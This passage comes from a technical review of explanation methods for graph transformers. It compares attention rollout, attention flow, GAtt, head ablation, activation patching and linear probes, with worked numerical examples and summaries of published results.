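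Zhang and colleagues report the best result among several test distributions for each case, which raises the scores, so the smallest gains mean little. Many scores on a synthetic dataset of triangles were exactly zero because the extracted pattern was often just a path of three nodes, which matched almost everywhere and left no nodes to penalise. A zero can therefore reflect the extraction step rather than the explainer. Known answers lowered the accuracy of GINs under two shifts on another molecular dataset, possibly because the chemists' annotations missed some of the useful evidence.

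The score also measures something other than faithfulness, so an accurate explanation of a bad model can score low. If a network classifies acids by counting oxygens, a faithful explanation will highlight the oxygens, but a new model trained to focus on them will fail on molecules where counting oxygens gives the wrong answer. Azzolin and colleagues show that even when a model identifies the correct subgraph, changes to the rest of the graph can alter its prediction if the prediction still depends on the rest.

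This score doesn't require cutting up the input, so for graph transformers it would avoid the choice between old and recalculated encodings. Zhang and colleagues did not test any graph transformers.

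## Attention weights as explanations

A graph transformer produces many attention matrices, but an explanation usually needs a single score per node. Researchers use several methods to reduce the matrices to scores. None of these methods changes the graph, so the positional encodings don't become outdated. But different methods can identify different nodes as the most important, even in a tiny network.

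### From attention matrices to node scores

Suppose a network with two layers and one head per layer makes a prediction for node 1 of a three-node graph, and all nodes can attend to each other. In the second layer, node 1 gives a weight of 0.1 to itself, 0.8 to node 2 and 0.1 to node 3. The first-layer weights are

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.2 & 0.7 \\ 0.2 & 0.2 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

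Row $i$ contains the weights that node $i$ gives to nodes 1, 2 and 3.

The simplest reading uses only the last layer's attention weights, which rank node 2 first. This is a common way to explain vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches, but *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) notes that it gives only a partial view of how information flows. Node 2's vector is already a mixture by the second layer, because in the first layer node 2 had a weight of 0.7 on node 3 and only 0.2 on itself. Much of what node 1 receives from node 2 may therefore have come from node 3.

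Real layers have several heads, and most explanations average their attention weights. El and colleagues compared the two heads of small one-layer graph networks and found that their weights always correlated positively, though only weakly under unbiased global attention. They take this as support for averaging. But averaging the weights ignores each head's separate value matrix. If one head gives all its weight to node 2 and another gives all its weight to node 3, each node's average weight is 0.5, even if the second head's value matrix maps every vector to zero.

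To follow indirect routes through the layers, El and colleagues multiply the matrices. Node 3's score is the sum over all two-step routes from node 1:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.63$$

Nodes 1 and 2 get 0.16 and 0.21, so node 3 now ranks first. El and colleagues call the combined matrix an Attention Graph because its entries can be used as weights for directed edges between nodes.

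The plain product omits the skip connections, through which a node keeps its own vector from layer to layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed for text models, replaces each matrix $A$ with $(A+I)/2$ before multiplying, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Node 1's second-layer row becomes (0.55, 0.40, 0.05), and the final scores are 0.465, 0.3275 and 0.2075. Node 1 itself now comes first. Multiplying out the two layers shows why:

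$$\frac{A_2 + I}{2} \cdot \frac{A_1 + I}{2} = \frac{A_2 A_1 + A_2 + A_1 + I}{4}$$

Two-layer rollout averages four matrices: the plain product, each layer's own attention weights and the identity matrix. The identity matrix alone adds 0.25 to node 1's score for itself, whatever the network has learned. Giving attention and the skip connection equal weight is an assumption, since their vectors can differ greatly in size. If the identity matrix had a share of 0.3 instead of 0.5 in each layer, node 3 would rank first again, with a score of 0.35.

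Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe. A node's score is the largest amount that can flow between it and the node whose prediction is being explained. With two layers, each route carries the smaller of its two weights, so node 1's score is 0.55 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.65.

| Reading | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 |
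|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.10 |
| Plain product | 0.16 | 0.21 | **0.63** |
| Rollout | **0.465** | 0.3275 | 0.2075 |
| Attention flow | **0.65** | 0.60 | 0.45 |

Flow ranks the nodes in the same order as rollout here but separates them less sharply, as Abnar and Zuidema also observed on text. It takes much more computation, too. They put the number of steps at the number of layers times the square of the number of tokens for rollout, and at the square of that product for flow. For ten layers and a graph of 1,000 nodes, flow would take about ten million times as many steps as rollout.

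Explaining a graph-level prediction with rollout requires a row of the rollout matrix that represents the whole graph. *BiScale-GTR* (2026), which presents a molecular graph transformer, uses a special token for this purpose. It applies rollout from that token to the tokens for molecular fragments, then passes each fragment's score on to its atoms, so the result can't show which atom within a fragment mattered. If a network instead averages its node vectors, the natural equivalent is to average the rows of the rollout matrix.

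The original evidence for rollout comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, then replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured the effect on the predicted probability. The rank correlation between this effect and the last layer's attention weights was only 0.29, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. On a second model, which classified the sentiment of sentences, they compared the scores with gradients, and the correlations for all three methods were only 0.09 to 0.14. So rollout can improve considerably on raw attention, but not reliably. Ali and colleagues tested rollout on graph transformers in their Graphormer experiments, and its scores appear below alongside those of gradient and relevance methods.

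The theoretical case for rollout is also limited. Fallani, Nugmanov and colleagues (2024), in *Pretraining Graph Transformers with Atom-in-a-Molecule Quantum Properties for Improved ADMET Modeling*, derive it from the skip connections of a simplified attention-only network, but note that the argument holds only for a single head. Attention flow has a stronger mathematical property. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, cite a proof that its scores are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a total fairly among contributors, while raw attention weights can't be. But the total here is the flow through the attention matrices, so the scores don't necessarily divide the model's output fairly.

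### What the scores leave out

All four readings use the attention weights without the value vectors. Suppose that in the example, with an attention weight of 1, the value vector of node 1 would add 1.0 to the predicted class's score, that of node 2 would add −0.5 and that of node 3 would add 6.0. Multiplying these amounts by the last layer's attention weights gives contributions of 0.1, −0.4 and 0.6. Node 2 has 80% of the attention but lowers the score, and node 3 contributes most with a weight of only 0.1.

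The readings also omit the feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Feed-forward networks don't move information between nodes, but they can amplify or cancel information a node has just received. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, list these omissions for transformers that process tables of medical measurements. They therefore use rollout to study how attention spreads information, and say explicitly that they don't treat it as a faithful attribution. In GraphGPS, rollout and all other maps of the attention weights also omit the message-passing branch.

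Because attention weights are never negative, a high score can't show whether a node counted for or against the prediction. The weights also aren't specific to a class. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out that rollout is the same whichever class has the highest score. For a network that classifies molecules as mutagenic or not, rollout would therefore give the same map for a molecule whichever of the two classes it was meant to explain.

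Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the missing sign matters. Their test takes the input feature $x^*$ with the largest explanation weight, ignoring its sign, and removes it. It then calculates the drop in the model's confidence in its original prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

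The explanation fails if $\Delta C$ and the feature's explanation weight have opposite signs. For example, if removing the most attended atom raises the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.80 to 0.88, then $\Delta C$ is −0.08. The attention weight is positive, so this counts as a violation.

Their models processed text, or text and images together. Raw attention failed in 31% of cases on restaurant and business reviews, 28% on news articles and 40% on questions about images. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which supplies a sign, reduced these rates to 2%, 3% and 6%. Keeping only the sign of the gradient reduced them less, to 16%, 18% and 27%. Adding layers to the network made violations more common for almost every method.

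The test is arguably fair to raw attention, even though attention weights aren't meant to have a sign, because people who highlight the most attended atoms usually present them as reasons for the prediction. In the worst of these settings, the top feature worked against the prediction in two cases out of five. Because the test relies on removing features, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of doing so. Applying it to a graph transformer would also require deciding whether to keep the old positional encodings or recalculate them.

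### The dispute over attention as explanation

Language model researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks, which read text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

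Jain and Wallace found that attention weights did not consistently agree with gradients, and that different weights could produce almost the same output. In recurrent networks for text classification, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, compared with 0.65 to 0.81 in simpler networks that process each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes information from different words before it applies attention, so a weight no longer refers to a single word. In a graph transformer, every layer after the first likewise applies attention to nodes whose information has already been mixed. For one negative film review, Jain and Wallace could move the focus from the word "waste" to the word "was" while the predicted score stayed at 0.01. They argue that the two words can't both be responsible, so highlighting either is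 misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace adjusted the weights for each text separately, after training. In the actual network, trained components compute the weights, and no network had been shown to produce the alternative ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention may offer *an* explanation even if other explanations exist.

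They proposed several tests of their own. In one, they trained networks with all attention weights fixed to be equal. On news articles, the F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.964 with learned weights and 0.960 with equal ones, so attention could hardly explain those predictions. On medical records used to identify diabetes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, but the weights differed less from the originals than those Jain and Wallace had found.

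Finally, they gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. On the diabetes records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with those of the imitating network and 0.404 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter for the task. This does not show that the weights are faithful, because a word can be useful for the task even if the first network did not rely on it.

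The two sides partly disagree about what an explanation must do. If it must show which atoms a prediction depended on, it is a serious objection that the network would have made the same prediction with different attention weights. This is not a problem if the explanation only has to give one reasonable account of the prediction.

Simple algebra shows that such alternatives are common in graph transformers. If two nodes have the same value vector, moving weight from one to the other doesn't change the head's output. More generally, if a head's value vectors have length 16 and the graph has more than 17 nodes, the weights can always be changed without changing the output. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, which leaves a unique remainder. This determines which weights to report for a layer, but not how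 much the layer's output affects the prediction.

Research on graph models has mostly continued without resolving whether attention weights explain predictions. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) observes that a number of graph models rely on attention for interpretability, even though its validity as an explanation is contested.

### Attention Graphs on seven datasets

El and colleagues carried out the most direct study of what graph transformers attend to. They used seven node-classification datasets: two citation networks, two sets of linked Wikipedia articles and three sets of university webpages. Linked nodes usually belong to the same class in the citation networks and to different classes in the other datasets. For example, 81% of edges join nodes of the same class in Cora, a citation network, compared with 11% in Texas, a set of webpages.

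They compared four designs that differ only in their attention. Two use local attention, one with fixed weights and the other with learned weights. The other two use global attention, and one of these adds a bias of $1/d$ to the score of each pair of nodes, where $d$ is the length of the shortest path between them. This is a simplified version of Graphormer's distance bias. Each network had one or two layers, and those with learned weights had one or two heads.

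To test whether global attention follows the input graph, El and colleagues kept only the strongest entries of each Attention Graph, about as many as the input graph has edges, and calculated the F1 score between these entries and the real edges. Because the two sets are about the same size, F1 is roughly the share of edges that the attention recovers. Across all network sizes, it ranged from 28% to 86% with the distance bias and from 0.07% to 3.69% without it.

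The table shows the networks with two layers and two heads. The "random pairs" column gives the overlap expected from picking the same number of node pairs at random, calculated from each dataset's size.

| Dataset | F1, biased (%) | F1, unbiased (%) | Random pairs (%) | Accuracy, biased | Accuracy, unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 37.94 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Citeseer | 39.02 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
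| Chameleon | 33.98 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Squirrel | 50.10 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Cornell | 48.95 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Texas | 47.14 | 2.95 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Wisconsin | 41.12 | 1.47 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

Without the bias, the overlap is close to chance and sometimes below it. Consistent with this, the average attention weight on a non-neighbour was between 0.55 and 1.28 times that on a neighbour in the unbiased networks, but at most 0.03 times in the networks with the bias.

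Neither result is very surprising given the designs. The bias directly favours nearby nodes, which partly explains the high overlap. El and colleagues describe no positional encodings for the network without the bias. If it had none, it received the nodes' features but no information about the edges, and its attention could match the graph only where linked nodes happened to have similar features. The low scores therefore don't show that a global graph transformer with positional encodings would ignore the graph.

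El and colleagues also report that different attention patterns can lead to similar accuracy. In the biased networks, particularly those with two layers, nodes mostly attended to themselves. In the unbiased ones, a few nodes received high attention from all the others. El and colleagues conclude that the two designs solve the task with different algorithms, and that this difference can't be detected from accuracy alone.

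The networks have similar accuracy only on the three sets of webpages, Cornell, Texas and Wisconsin. These are small, with 183 to 251 nodes, and the results varied by several percentage points between training runs. On the other four datasets, the biased network in the table was ahead by 5 to 17 points. The webpage results still suggest that a plot of one network's attention weights is a poor guide to how another network with the same accuracy distributes its attention.

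El and colleagues describe attention but don't test whether it is faithful. They didn't remove nodes or change attention weights to see whether the predictions changed. Nodes could attend mostly to themselves because their own features decide the class, or because attention contributes little and the weights must still sum to one. The Attention Graph would look the same in both cases. El and colleagues acknowledge that matrix multiplication may miss non-linear interactions between layers, and that a single matrix may oversimplify what the heads and layers do.

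Deberaldini Netto, Eliasof and Ruiz (*Attention Graphons*, 2026) also treat attention as a weighted graph, using the raw scores before the softmax. On several datasets, they find that the overall pattern of these scores becomes stable as graphs get larger. This may help predict attention on a large graph from smaller ones, but it too describes attention rather than providing evidence about what drives the predictions.

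### Reference nodes and attention sinks

El and colleagues use the term "reference nodes" for nodes that receive attention from across the graph. These nodes appear as vertical stripes in the matrix and are more pronounced in two-layer networks and on the larger Wikipedia datasets. El and colleagues suggest that the network classifies each node by comparing it with the reference nodes. If so, they would be part of the explanation for almost every prediction.

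Some of the striping could come from multiplying the layers' attention matrices, which tends to make the rows more alike. In the three-node example, rows 1 and 2 of the first layer place 60% of their weight differently, and no other pair differs by more. If the second layer's rows also differ by at most 60%, the rows of the product can differ by at most 36%. After ten such layers, the limit is below 1%. Every node would then have nearly the same explanation, and the plot would consist of vertical stripes.

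Biccari and colleagues analyse this effect in rollout, where adding the identity matrix slows it but doesn't necessarily prevent it. They found that the rows became more alike with depth in their medical transformers, and they stress that a common row pattern isn't in itself evidence that the network has learned anything. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones would help to separate the effects of multiplication and training on reference nodes. Multiplication can't fully explain the stripes, though, because El and colleagues also saw them in networks with one layer.

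Another possibility is that reference nodes are attention sinks. In language models, many heads put most of their attention on the first token, even when it has no meaning. A head's weights must sum to one, so unneeded attention can go to such a token. In *Why don't Graph Transformers attend to the same token?*, Bismuth (2026) looked for sinks in graph transformers that predict a property of drug-like molecules with about 23 atoms. An atom counts as a sink in a head if it receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, about seven times its equal share.

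Sinks were common in GraphGPS and rare in GRIT, a graph transformer with no message-passing branch. In the most affected layer, about 42% of heads shared the same sink in GraphGPS, compared with 9% in GRIT. The main cause was the formula for the attention scores. GraphGPS uses the standard product of query and key, which can grow without limit if a node's vector is large, while GRIT's formula keeps the scores bounded. When Bismuth gave GRIT the standard formula and changed nothing else, the share of heads with the same sink rose to 68%.

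Bismuth then tested whether the most attended atom mattered by removing all attention to it in every layer, and doing the same for a random atom. The ratio of the first error to the second was 1.01 in GraphGPS, so the most attended atom mattered about as much as a random one. In GRIT the ratio was 2.06, but this result is less certain because it comes from three training runs and has a wide margin of error (±0.79). When Bismuth redistributed the removed attention among the other atoms, the GRIT ratio fell to 1.35, with a margin of error that includes 1.

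A high attention weight can therefore be informative in one graph transformer and almost uninformative in another, even on the same molecules. El and colleagues' networks use the standard product, so their reference nodes may also have little effect on the predictions. But the tasks are very different, and only a similar removal test on their networks could show whether this is the case.

Symmetry can also make attention uninformative. In a ring of identical atoms and bonds, every atom must receive the same attention if the positional encodings respect the symmetry. Each atom of a six-atom ring then receives exactly 1/6 of the attention on average, whatever the network has learned. Laplacian eigenvectors break the symmetry arbitrarily, and with these encodings one of Bismuth's transformers put 99.9% of its attention on a single atom of such a ring. That atom appears important in the attention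 map, although the atoms are chemically interchangeable.

### GAtt: tracing local attention to edges

Local attention is easier to connect to the input because each weight belongs to an edge or a node's self-loop. An edge's usual score is the average of its weights over heads and layers. In *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*, Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this average misrepresents how the network reaches a prediction, and propose a correction called GAtt.

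GAtt uses the computation tree of the node whose prediction it explains. That node is the root, the nodes it attends to in the last layer are one level down, the nodes those attend to in the previous layer are on the next level, and so on. An edge near the root can appear several times. In a two-layer network, an edge that ends at the root node appears once for the last layer and again for the first, because the root also attends to itself. An edge two steps away appears only once, for the first layer. Its last-layer weight doesn't affect the prediction, but the average over layers still includes it.

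GAtt adds up all the appearances of an edge, and multiplies each by the attention weights on the way to the root. For the edge from node $i$ to node $j$ and a prediction for node $v$, the score is

$$\phi^{v}_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \big[A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_{m+1}\big]_{vj}\, \big[A_m\big]_{ji}$$

The last factor is the weight that $j$ gives to $i$ in layer $m$. The product before it is the attention that $v$ gives to $j$ through the later layers. The last layer has no later layers, so its product is the identity matrix.

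Shin and colleagues give an example from a two-layer GAT. An edge that ends at the root node has a weight of 0.9 in the first layer and 0.25 in the last, and the root's weight on itself in the last layer is also 0.25. GAtt scores the edge at 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.475, while the plain average is 0.575. A second edge, two steps away, might have a weight of 0.9 in both layers and reach the root through a neighbour with a weight of 0.25. Averaging gives this edge 0.9 and ranks it above the closer one, whereas GAtt gives it 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and ranks it below.

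To test faithfulness, Shin and colleagues set an edge's attention score to zero before the softmax and measured the drop in the probability of the predicted class. They correlated these drops with the GAtt scores on seven datasets, using two- and three-layer networks. For GAT, the correlations ranged from 0.69 to 0.88, compared with 0.05 to 0.37 for plain averaging. Both parts of the correction raised the correlation. For a three-layer GAT on Cora, it was 0.86 with GAtt, 0.64 without the multiplication along the path, and 0.69 when the appearances were averaged instead of added.

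The gains were much smaller for GATv2, a revision of GAT that computes attention scores differently. GAtt's correlations ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, still usually better than averaging, which stayed between −0.06 and 0.06. GAtt did better at predicting whether the class would change, scoring between 0.64 and nearly 1 for GATv2 (0.5 is chance).

The test itself may explain part of the gap. Setting a score to zero before the softmax doesn't remove the edge, and it increases the edge's weight if the original score was negative. The test also changes only attention, so it can't detect whether an explanation misses effects from elsewhere in the network.

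GAtt also matched the correct explanations built into the test data more closely than averaging did. One dataset simulates the spread of an infection, and the correct explanation is the path from an infected node to the target. On this dataset, the edge AUC for a three-layer GAT was 0.998 with GAtt and 0.879 with averaging. For GATv2, it was 0.863 with GAtt and 0.472, slightly worse than random, with averaging.

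An analyst can apply the formula to global attention. In the three-node example, the link from node 2 to node 1 would get 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.83, and the link from node 3 to node 2 would get 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Both scores are well above the rest and trace a plausible route from node 3 through node 2 to node 1. But under global attention these links need not be edges of the input graph, so the highest score could go to a pair of nodes with no edge between them. GAtt also cannot convert a bond's effects on Graphormer's distance bias into a score for the bond.

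GAtt favors edges near the target because they appear more often in the computation tree under local attention. This reason doesn't hold under global attention, where every node is one step from every other and the number of appearances no longer depends on distance in the graph. A graph transformer also has skip connections and feed-forward networks, which a standard GAT layer lacks. Adding an identity matrix, as rollout does, would account for the skip connections but not the feed-forward networks.

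Shin and colleagues leave graph transformers out of their study because transformers already have more advanced attention-based methods. Those methods, including rollout, score tokens, which are nodes in most graph transformers. Someone who wants to know which bond in a molecule mattered therefore still has no attention-based way to find out.

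## Testing attention by changing the model's internals

Changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on its output tests attention more directly than the readings so far, which leave the network unchanged. If an attention head matters for a prediction, switching it off or replacing its output should change that prediction. Researchers developed most of these tests for language models and have only recently applied them to graph transformers.

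### Head ablation

Head ablation switches off one head and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Researchers replace the head's output vectors for the nodes before the layer combines them with those of the other heads. They then run the remaining layers and compare the new output with the original. This takes one extra run per head, or 384 runs for the larger Graphormer.

Zero ablation replaces the head's vectors with zeros, while mean ablation replaces them with the head's average output over many inputs. Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the "acid" score of acetic acid and 1.8 to that of the average molecule. Zero ablation lowers acetic acid's score by 2.0, so the head looks crucial, but mean ablation lowers it by only 0.2, the part specific to acetic acid. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of language models, uses zero ablation but presents it only as a test of sensitivity to removing heads,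 and notes that mean ablation is often preferable for reconstructing a circuit. Researchers can compute a separate average for each position in a sentence, but the nodes of a graph have no fixed order, so the average has to cover all nodes, or all nodes of one kind, such as oxygens.

Kadem and Zheng (2026) point out in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* that ablation mainly tests whether a head is necessary, not whether it is sufficient. Ablation also doesn't show what the head does, since one head can have several functions. It doesn't identify which nodes supplied the head's information either, because that requires blocking individual attention weights, as Bismuth did with the most attended atoms.

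### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a head's output with the output it has on a different input. Suppose a network predicts the distance between nodes 1 and 4 in the chain 1–2–3–4, which is 3. Moving one edge, so that node 4 is joined to node 1 instead of node 3, reduces the distance to 1. The researcher runs the network on both graphs and stores the activations. They then run the original graph again, but give one head the output it had on the altered graph. If the prediction falls from 3 to 1.4, this one replacement accounts for 80% of the difference:

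$$\frac{3 - 1.4}{3 - 1} = 0.8$$

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for such experiments, describes patching in this direction. *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) describes the reverse, which puts the original activation into the run on the altered input and measures how much of the original answer returns. The two methods can give different results, for example when two heads both carry the distance and either is enough to produce the answer. Disrupting one head then has no effect, but restoring one recovers the whole answer.

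Patching can detect only what differs between the two graphs. Both graphs in the example have four nodes, so a head that counts nodes would have the same output on each, and patching it would change nothing.

For graph transformers, patching has an advantage over deleting edges from the input because each of the two initial runs uses an intact graph with its own correct positional encodings. But the patched run combines a head's output from one graph with the encodings of the other. If the encodings are Laplacian eigenvectors and a sign flips between the graphs, the patch also carries over this meaningless difference. The two graphs should also have matching tokens. In TokenGT, this favors moving an edge over deleting one, which would remove a token.

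### Linear probes

A linear probe tests what information a network's internal vectors contain. The researcher freezes the network, collects its vectors for many graphs and trains a linear model to predict a property from them, such as whether a molecule contains a benzene ring. If the probe predicts the property accurately for new molecules, the vectors contain that information in a form a linear model can extract.

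Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, probed four graph transformers and two message-passing networks trained to predict an energy property of molecules. They used 100,000 molecules to train the probes and 20,000 to test them. For ten chemical substructures, the average AUC was 0.97 to nearly 1 for the transformers, compared with 0.93 for GCN and 0.80 for GIN. This suggests that graph transformers learn more chemistry, but networks with random weights did almost as well:

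| Model | Substructures, trained (AUC) | Substructures, untrained (AUC) | 3D shape, trained (R²) | 3D shape, untrained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphormer | 0.965 | 0.975 | 0.417 | −0.279 |
| GRPE | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.610 | 0.186 |
| GraphGPS | 0.971 | 0.981 | 0.505 | 0.541 |
| TokenGT | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.589 | 0.083 |

Training improved the substructure score only for TokenGT, so the substructures are readable mainly because of the input features and the networks' design. Training did make information about the molecule's 3D shape easier to read, except in GraphGPS. Researchers who probe a trained network without an untrained baseline can easily credit training with something the design already provides.

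Comparing probe results within one network also helps. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studied a text-style transformer that finds paths in trees, where two consecutive tokens represent each edge. The study probed the network's vectors before and after the first layer. After that layer, a probe could read the whole edge from the second token's position but not from the first token's, which supports the view that an attention head copies the first token onto the second.

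Even a good probe result doesn't show that the network uses the information. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the information from the vectors to see whether the prediction changes, but they left that experiment for future work.

### Scoring individual heads in graph transformers

In *DARTS-GT*, Chakraborty and Minary (2025) used zero ablation to measure how important each head is for individual graphs. They compared three models: GraphGPS, Dwivedi and Bresson's standard graph transformer, and their own model, DARTS-GT. In DARTS-GT, queries come directly from the node vectors, while keys and values come from a message-passing step. An automatic search picks the type of message passing for each layer.

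For head $m$ in layer $\ell$, the head deviation is the change in the loss (the model's error on a graph $G$ with true label $y$) when that head is off:

$$\delta_{m,\ell} = \mathrm{loss}\big(f^{-m,\ell}(G),\, y\big) - \mathrm{loss}\big(f(G),\, y\big)$$

If the loss rises from 0.20 to 0.26, the deviation is 0.06. Two further scores summarise the heads for each graph. Specialization is the standard deviation of the head deviations, so it is high when some heads matter much more than others. Focus measures whether the $k$ most important heads attend to the same nodes:

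$$\mathrm{Focus}(G) = \frac{1}{\binom{k}{2}} \sum_{p<q} \frac{|N_p \cap N_q|}{|N_p \cup N_q|}$$

Here $N_p$ contains the 10% of nodes that receive the most attention in head $p$. In one molecule of 17 atoms, $N_p$ was a single atom for each head. Two of DARTS-GT's top four heads attended most to atom 1 and the other two to atom 9. Two of the six pairs of heads therefore agreed, giving a Focus of 0.33.

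The comparison covered two datasets. MolHIV has 41,127 molecules, each labelled by whether it inhibits HIV. Peptides-struct has 15,535 peptides, with 151 nodes on average, and the networks predict several structural properties of each peptide. The table shows the median over the test graphs.

| Dataset | Model | Attention | Specialization | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolHIV | Standard | Local | 0.000634 | 0.533 |
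| MolHIV | GraphGPS | Local | 0.000044 | 0.573 |
| MolHIV | GraphGPS | Global | 0.000091 | 0.111 |
| MolHIV | DARTS-GT | Local | 0.00124 | 0.555 |
| Peptides-struct | Standard | Global | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| Peptides-struct | GraphGPS | Global | 0.038 | 0.085 |
| Peptides-struct | DARTS-GT | Global | 0.044 | 0.129 |

DARTS-GT came first or second on every measure, and Chakraborty and Minary conclude that it is the most consistently interpretable of the three models. They caution that two datasets are too few to establish a general trend, that individual graphs vary considerably, and that the scores measure how hard a model is to interpret rather than which model is better.

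The standard model's Focus score of 0.067 on Peptides-struct is close to chance, since two random sets that each contain 10% of a large graph's nodes have an expected overlap of about 0.05. The high scores on MolHIV may come from local attention itself. An atom with several neighbours tends to receive more attention in every head, especially if some of those neighbours have no other neighbour to attend to, so different heads can agree on an atom whatever they have learned. The paper's formula for local attention also seems to contain an error. Read literally, it adds up the weights each node gives, which always sum to one, instead of the weights it receives.

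Focus uses attention weights to select nodes. Chakraborty and Minary ablate heads but not nodes, so their experiments provide causal evidence only about heads. Their claim to identify the nodes that drive predictions goes beyond this evidence.

Using the loss to explain a prediction also has drawbacks. It requires the true label, and it measures whether a head helped the network get the right answer. If a prediction is wrong, the head responsible for the mistake may have a negative deviation and rank last. In a regression task, the prediction could even move from 0.5 too high to 0.5 too low without changing the absolute error.

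### Does conspicuous attention matter more?

Chakraborty and Minary found no reliable link between how striking a head's attention map looks and how much the head matters. For one peptide with 209 nodes, the most important head in GraphGPS had a mostly dark map because its attention was concentrated on a few nodes. One node received a total attention of 17.9, compared with an average of 1. Removing this head raised the error by 0.317, while removing a head with bright, evenly spread attention raised it by 0.113. The standard model showed the opposite pattern, with a deviation of 0.262 for a head with evenly spread attention and 0.188 for a concentrated one.

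These examples show that neither pattern reliably indicates a head's importance, but the contrast is smaller than the paper suggests. The paper describes the bright GraphGPS head as having minimal impact, although the head was among the three most important for that graph and had more than a third of the top head's effect.

In a broader test, Chakraborty and Minary measured the entropy of each head's attention, which is low when a few nodes receive most of it. For each test graph in Peptides-struct, they calculated the rank correlation between entropy and head deviation in DARTS-GT. The median was 0.167, with a standard deviation of 0.437. A positive value means that heads with more diffuse attention mattered more, although the paper interprets the sign the opposite way. They conclude that the relationship varies fundamentally between graphs.

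The weak median correlation supports their view that entropy can't replace ablation. The variation is harder to interpret because each correlation comes from only eight heads, four in each of the network's two layers. Even if entropy and importance were unrelated, the correlations would have a standard deviation of about 0.38, so most of the variation could be noise.

### Circuits in a TokenGT-style model

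Ablating heads one at a time ranks them but doesn't explain how they work together. Shin, Jeong and Han (2026), in *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers*, looked for such an explanation, called a circuit, in a transformer that, like TokenGT, receives nodes and edges as separate tokens. They inspected attention maps by hand and used activation patching and linear probes on three tasks: counting a node's neighbours (its degree), deciding whether a node belongs to a ring, and predicting the shortest-path distance between nodes.

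In the degree and ring tasks, probes could recover the answer from early layers. Probe accuracy across layers also tracked the effects of ablation, so the evidence is stronger than probing alone would give. The network used degree-like information directly to count neighbours.

For the ring task, the network collected evidence that nodes were not in a ring, rather than detecting cycles. A node with only one neighbour, for example, can't belong to a ring. If the network uses such evidence, an explanation that highlights the ring would be plausible but not faithful. The shortcut could also fail on some graphs, because a node on a path between two rings has two neighbours, like many ring nodes, but is not in a ring.

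The model seemed to use several layers for the shortest-path task. Early heads built up information about which nodes are connected, and a single head in the middle of the network then did something resembling part of a breadth-first search. This algorithm starts at one node, visits its neighbours, then their unvisited neighbours, and so on. The round in which it reaches a node gives that node's distance from the start. Linking each node to the one it was reached from produces a tree, and Shin, Jeong and Han compare the head's behaviour to selecting this tree.

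The comparison has limits. Shin, Jeong and Han write only that the evidence "shows signs of" a multi-layer pipeline. The conference abstract of *Discovering Mechanisms in Tokenized Graph Transformers* calls the central component an "adjacency-copy head", followed by layers that refine a distance-like representation. Copying which nodes are adjacent is simpler than choosing a search tree, though both descriptions fit a head that passes information along edges.

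The heads took on distinct roles when the model was trained on shuffled node orders, but were only weakly specialised when the order was fixed. This is probably because a fixed order lets the network use a token's position in the sequence, while shuffling forces it to use the node identifiers. The clear circuits may therefore depend on shuffling and may not appear in other TokenGT-style models.

### When other heads compensate

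A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a head is unused, because other heads may provide the same information. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) gives an example from a language model with an accuracy of 0.843 on a test task. Removing any one of four heads left the accuracy between 0.60 and 0.83. Removing all four reduced it to 0.151, a loss of 0.69, while the four separate losses add up to 0.37. Removing four other heads from the same layer had no effect.

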